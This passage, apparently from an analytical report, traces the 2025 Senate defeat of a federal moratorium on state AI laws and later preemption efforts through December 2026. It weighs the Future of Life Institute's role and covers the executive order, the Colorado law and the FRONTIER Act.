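Blackburn had two particular concerns, children's online safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the country music industry had championed. Over the weekend, she and Cruz reached a deal that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness. The deal kept the link to broadband money and the condition that state laws place no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium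 from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

The coalition that FLI had joined responded on Monday 30 June. Like Cantwell, the signers thought the burden test would cancel the exemptions, because many of the laws "burden AI systems by design". They added that states would have to prove that a law passed the test, and that technology companies could use the test's vague wording to challenge almost any state law in court, including in cases already under way. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also expected many lawsuits, which could leave the country with a different kind of patchwork.

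The signers were not reassured by the shorter term either, since temporary federal moratoria can become permanent, as the one on internet taxes did.

The signers also argued that $500 million was so little money that many states would refuse it and keep their AI laws, leaving the patchwork intact. This is hard to reconcile with their other objections, because a moratorium that many states avoided would have done less damage than its opponents feared. The claims are compatible only if some states took the money, perhaps because their budgets were tight, and lost the power to enforce their laws. The signers did predict that outcome for "a handful of states", but it is a much smaller harm than the loss of AI laws nationwide, which the 27 June letter had warned of.

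### Blackburn's withdrawal and the vote

On the same Monday, Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced an amendment to strike the whole provision. The American Civil Liberties Union backed the amendment and told senators that it would count their votes in its ratings (ACLU, 2025).

Blackburn abandoned the compromise that night, less than 24 hours after agreeing to it. She then joined Cantwell in offering the same amendment, which Markey and the Maine Republican Susan Collins also sponsored. Blackburn said there were "problems with the language" of the deal (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Associated Press). On the Senate floor she complained that Congress had failed to pass bills on online privacy and on AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. "But you know who has passed it? It is our states,"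 she said.

The Senate was then in a "vote-a-rama", a long series of votes on amendments to a budget bill, which lasted 27 hours according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Cruz withdrew the compromise and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. The roll call came at around 4:30 on Tuesday morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), and 99 senators, including Cruz, voted to strike the moratorium.

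The count therefore overstates how many senators opposed the moratorium. Its sponsor had given up by the time they voted, so a senator who still supported it could gain nothing by voting to keep it, and would have gone on record against child-safety groups and Republican governors. Cruz had offered a voice vote, which would have produced no count, but Blackburn declined.

The Senate also never voted on the compromise. Senators struck the ten-year version that was still in the bill, so the result is weak evidence of how many of them would have accepted five years with exemptions. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stuck with it. He had an obvious reason to say so, but Jim Steyer, a leading opponent who runs Common Sense Media, similarly said that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived".

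Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against the amendment. He may have supported the moratorium, or, because he opposed the budget bill as a whole, he may have seen no reason to help remove a provision that was causing trouble for it.

The compromise would also have faced trouble in the House. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, and other members said they would not approve the final bill if it included the AI provision. The House passed the bill without it on 3 July by 218 votes to 214. If two Republicans had switched from yes to no, the bill would have failed on a tie. Republican leaders might therefore have had to drop the moratorium even if Blackburn had kept to the deal.

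### Who deserves the credit?

Cruz blamed "outside interests" for killing the deal. He told the Senate that those who "hated the moratorium" included China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, the leader of a teachers' union, and "transgender groups and radical left-wing groups". Brown and O'Brien pointed out that he didn't mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed it. Their account of his list doesn't include FLI.

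He was right that outside groups fought the compromise. The American Federation of Teachers signed four of the five coalition letters, and the 30 June letter reached senators within about a day of the deal. But he did not mention the people whose opposition was most likely to sway a Republican senator.

Blackburn has the strongest claim to credit. The provision had no realistic path through the Senate without the compromise, and her withdrawal ended it. It is less clear what changed her mind. The coalition's criticisms match her complaint about the language, but Cantwell was making the same criticisms, and Blackburn already had her own reasons. On 18 June, well before the deal, she had joined Cantwell and the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington in a public discussion of the moratorium's dangers. She may simply have decided, on a closer reading, that the text didn't protect the ELVIS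 Act.

The Republican governors probably did the most to spread opposition beyond a few senators. They made it an issue of states' rights, which allowed Republicans to reject the moratorium without appearing to side with Democrats or against the president. Sanders also presented the moratorium's removal as a win for Trump's bill and credited Blackburn with "leading the charge".

The coalition's contribution is harder to measure. Its May letters didn't stop the House from passing the moratorium. In June the coalition kept the provision in the news and gave senators a ready explanation of why the compromise was weak, when they had only hours to study the text. Issue One credited "pushback from civil society groups and key lawmakers", though it was partly praising its own side. The coalition probably made it harder for Blackburn to defend the deal, but it needed a Republican senator willing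 to abandon the deal.

FLI's visible role in that coalition was minor. It was one of more than 130 signers of a letter that other groups had organized. Judging by senators' own explanations, the arguments that moved them were about children, artists, broadband money and states' rights. Blackburn's speech wasn't about superintelligence. Van Beek or Dentons may have persuaded someone in private, and public records might not show it. Without evidence of that, the Senate would probably have struck the moratorium even if FLI had stayed out of the fight. FLI didn't claim otherwise in its newsletter, which credited "a strong bipartisan coalition". Among groups that work mainly on AI, Encode and ARI have a better claim to credit than FLI, because Encode helped lead three of the letters and ARI helped start the petition.

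## How has preemption come back since, and how has FLI responded?

Supporters of preemption were trying again by November 2025, less than five months after the Senate vote. They have since pursued it through a defense bill, an executive order and several proposals for a federal standard. FLI publicly opposed the early attempts, but it seems to have taken no position on the bill that Congress is now most likely to consider.

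### The defense bill

In mid-November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill that Congress treats as must-pass, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was among those promoting the idea. President Trump joined in on social media, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard".

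The Byrd Rule doesn't apply to the NDAA, so this time nobody had to tie preemption to broadband money. But the NDAA needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Republicans needed at least seven Democrats. Republican leaders could hope that some senators who disliked preemption would still not want to hold up the defense budget. Trump's call for a federal standard also went beyond the 2025 moratorium, though Congress had no such standard ready to put in the bill.

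FLI gave its newsletter readers a form for telling their representatives to oppose the plan (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Echoing Van Beek's nail salon argument, Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, wrote in TIME that even "your local sandwich shop" has to meet safety standards, and that exempting AI companies would be "corporate welfare". In December, Congress passed the defense bill without preemption.

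### The executive order and Colorado

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Only the Constitution, a federal statute, or a regulation that a statute authorizes can preempt state law, so Trump told federal agencies to use the powers they already had. He directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD non-deployment funds, the grant money left after a state pays to build its broadband networks. He told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override state standards, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state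 AI laws.

All four measures are legally weaker than the 2025 moratorium would have been. The task force must persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute, but Congress has passed no general AI statute. Ted Cruz wanted Congress to attach the broadband condition. Trump attached his without Congress, so a state could argue that he had no right to add terms to money Congress had already granted. The communications commission regulates telephone, broadcast and internet networks, and its authority over AI models is doubtful. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president lacks the authority "to 'eliminate' state laws or to ban state AI regulation".

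The FTC proposed its policy statement on 1 July 2026, suggesting that federal law "impliedly" preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act to the extent that the two conflict. EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement is only an agency's opinion of what the law means, so judges would be free to disagree with it.

The first test in court was over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both sued, but Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It relies mainly on giving people notice, and according to EPIC it drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

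The administration therefore got much of what it wanted in Colorado without winning a case. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but Polis had worried about the original act since he signed it, and legislators had postponed it once in 2025, before Trump's order. At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC would get a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

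Political pressure may have mattered more than lawsuits in Republican states. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes the White House directly pressuring its allies in Florida and Utah. FLI accused the White House adviser David Sacks of trying to kill a child-safety bill in Utah after the administration had promised to leave such bills alone.

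### The White House recommendations

On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state AI laws. They had no legal force, so Congress would still have had to write and pass a bill. In *Statement*, a post on FLI's website, Jones (2026) took the recommendations as a sign that the December order was "fairly weak" without Congress.

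Marsha Blackburn, who had ended the 2025 compromise, proposed a competing bill. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it would have set a federal floor, overriding state AI laws only where they conflicted with it and leaving states free to adopt stronger protections. This is still preemption, but much milder than the moratorium she had helped defeat.

Kleinman responded for FLI that any framework with "federal preemption without meaningful guardrails isn't serious about protecting Americans". That condition would allow FLI to accept preemption in exchange for strong enough federal rules, though FLI didn't say in the statement how strong they would have to be. Jones was less careful, writing that "no one thinks preemption is a good idea except Big Tech". The polls from 2025 don't support that, since many voters liked the idea of one national policy.

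### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the first bipartisan preemption proposal in Congress on 4 June 2026, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte, who had backed the 2025 moratorium, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Two more members from each party supported the draft.

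The draft bill would have barred states for three years from passing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still have regulated activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model. The ban was much narrower and shorter than the 2025 moratorium, and Utah's rules for mental health chatbots and Virginia's deepfake law would almost certainly have survived it. The draft was stricter in one respect, because the 2025 House text would have stopped states only from enforcing laws, not from passing them.

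Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported which main state laws would be affected, according to Trahan's office. The draft would have preempted California's AB 2013, on disclosing training data, and the part of California's SB 942 on watermarking AI content. It would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which Trahan's office said meant replacing them with similar federal rules that state attorneys general could enforce. But the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the frontier laws would not be overridden, which seems inconsistent with both the draft's wording and Trahan's explanation.

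In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Each plan would have explained how the company:

- decides whether a model poses such a risk
- protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft
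- responds to serious safety incidents
- handles risks from using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight

Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. The draft also included incident reporting, whistleblower protections and a role for independent verification organizations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

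Much of this was already law in California, where SB 53 uses the same revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. The draft would mainly have added national coverage, larger penalties and outside checks. Its main drawback was that states could not have gone further for three years.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the draft would turn today's floor for state AI laws "into a federal ceiling", and he called preemption a "generational mistake" for a technology that changes so fast. ARI had already started running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

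Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he opposed it because a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft came fairly close to passing that test on frontier safety. It did worse on training data. Trahan's office described AB 2013 as preempted rather than federalized, which suggests that no federal rule would have replaced it.

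Steinhauser also said that states already do far more than the draft on child safety and consumer protection. That is true, but most of those laws concern products already in use, and the draft would not have preempted them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project therefore overstated her case when she said the draft traded away existing child-safety and consumer laws "for nothing in return". Laws that states might pass later are harder cases. If a state required companies to test companion chatbots for suicide risk before release, a company could argue that the state was regulating development.

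The Institute for Law & AI was more favorable. It argued that the government had recently improvised a heavy-handed response to a frontier AI company, using powers never designed for such systems and giving the company no due process. It wanted Congress to fix this as soon as possible.

### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of companies. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks, and report serious safety incidents. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published safety plan and a yearly independent audit. In the top tier, for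 companies with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed outside body would continually assess whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This would largely address the Institute for Law & AI's complaint about due process.

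The bill's preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. California's AB 2013 would probably survive, since it concerns training data. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, though the word "new" might seem to protect laws already on the books.

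FLI doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the June draft or the FRONTIER Act. Its 8 June statement, issued four days after the draft came out, addressed Anthropic's warning about AI systems that improve themselves. The FRONTIER Act fits the description "meaningful guardrails" much better than the White House recommendations did, since it would let the government stop a dangerous model. But it would do little about companion chatbots or jobs, which had become central to FLI's campaign by then.

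### FLI's campaign and the industry's

FLI played a minor part in the 2025 coalition but did much more in 2026. In February it launched an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) reported that the campaign could cost up to $8 million. It began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI pointed out that several of these states were considering AI laws. All five also had Senate elections that year. The ads praised "the hands who built this country" and warned that AI companies wanted to replace people. Megan Garcia, who had written to Congress against the moratorium after her son's death, supported the campaign.

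FLI also worked directly with a Republican state government. In March, Governor Ron DeSantis told Florida agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

The same month, FLI and a broad coalition published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of 33 principles. They include labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives in some cases of extreme harm (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*). Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, both endorsed the declaration. So did Encode, Public Citizen and the American Federation of Teachers, which had all worked against the moratorium. The declaration therefore gave FLI closer ties to groups that had done more than FLI to oppose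 the moratorium in 2025.

To show public support, FLI surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. FLI's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80% chose a future in which people stay in charge of AI and companies are accountable, while 10% chose fast, lightly regulated development. Among Trump voters, 73% chose the first option. That option also promised privacy, protection for children and limits on concentrated power, so its lead isn't surprising. A more useful result is that 74% wanted companies to test chatbots for risks such as suicidal thoughts before release. FLI didn't ask about preemption, and someone could agree with every principle in the survey and still prefer that Congress write the rules.

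Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), was the best-known group on the other side. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November 2025 it started a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. Nathan Leamer, who runs its advocacy arm, confirmed that the group would support preemption even without new federal consumer protections for AI, because laws on fraud and similar harms already existed. FLI had rejected preemption without new federal protections in its March statement.

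The $10 million campaign was about the same size as FLI's, but Leading the Future had far more in reserve. By June 2026 it had raised over $100 million and taken part in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fortune (2026) put spending on the 2026 elections at nearly $28 million by "pro-safety" groups, which support AI regulation, and $22 million by "pro-innovation" ones, and concluded that AI companies were getting little in return.

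Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Kleinman (2026), in *Statement*, probably claimed too much in declaring that "the pro-human movement is winning" and that voters had rewarded candidates who ran on regulating AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, reported some supporting evidence. One political committee backing such candidates won all six races in which it spent money, and 56% of voters in a poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But more voters named corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran, and Hiscott and Hendrycks thought AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear.

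### Where things stand in December 2026

States have kept legislating, and three now have laws aimed at frontier developers. Two of those laws take effect within weeks. The table draws on The Paypers' account of the New York law and on *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days |
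| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to California's, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These laws have much in common, which weakens the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, at least for frontier safety. A company that can report an incident within 72 hours can also meet California's deadline. The Illinois audits are the largest extra burden, and the FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits nationwide anyway.

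The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action by September beyond the bill's referral to two committees in July. The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Trahan has already changed her position on preemption. On 19 November she published an outline that calls for "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast. It would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal bill does and override weaker ones. This is close to what Blackburn proposed in March, and it would meet Carson's objection to a federal ceiling. Someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, Illinois might require better audits than the federal government but slower incident reports.

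The election makes a bill like Trahan's more likely to pass the House, but it will still need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Trump still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). A federal floor would give AI companies much less of the uniformity they want, because any state could still add stricter rules. Republicans who support preemption mainly for uniformity would have little reason to vote for it.
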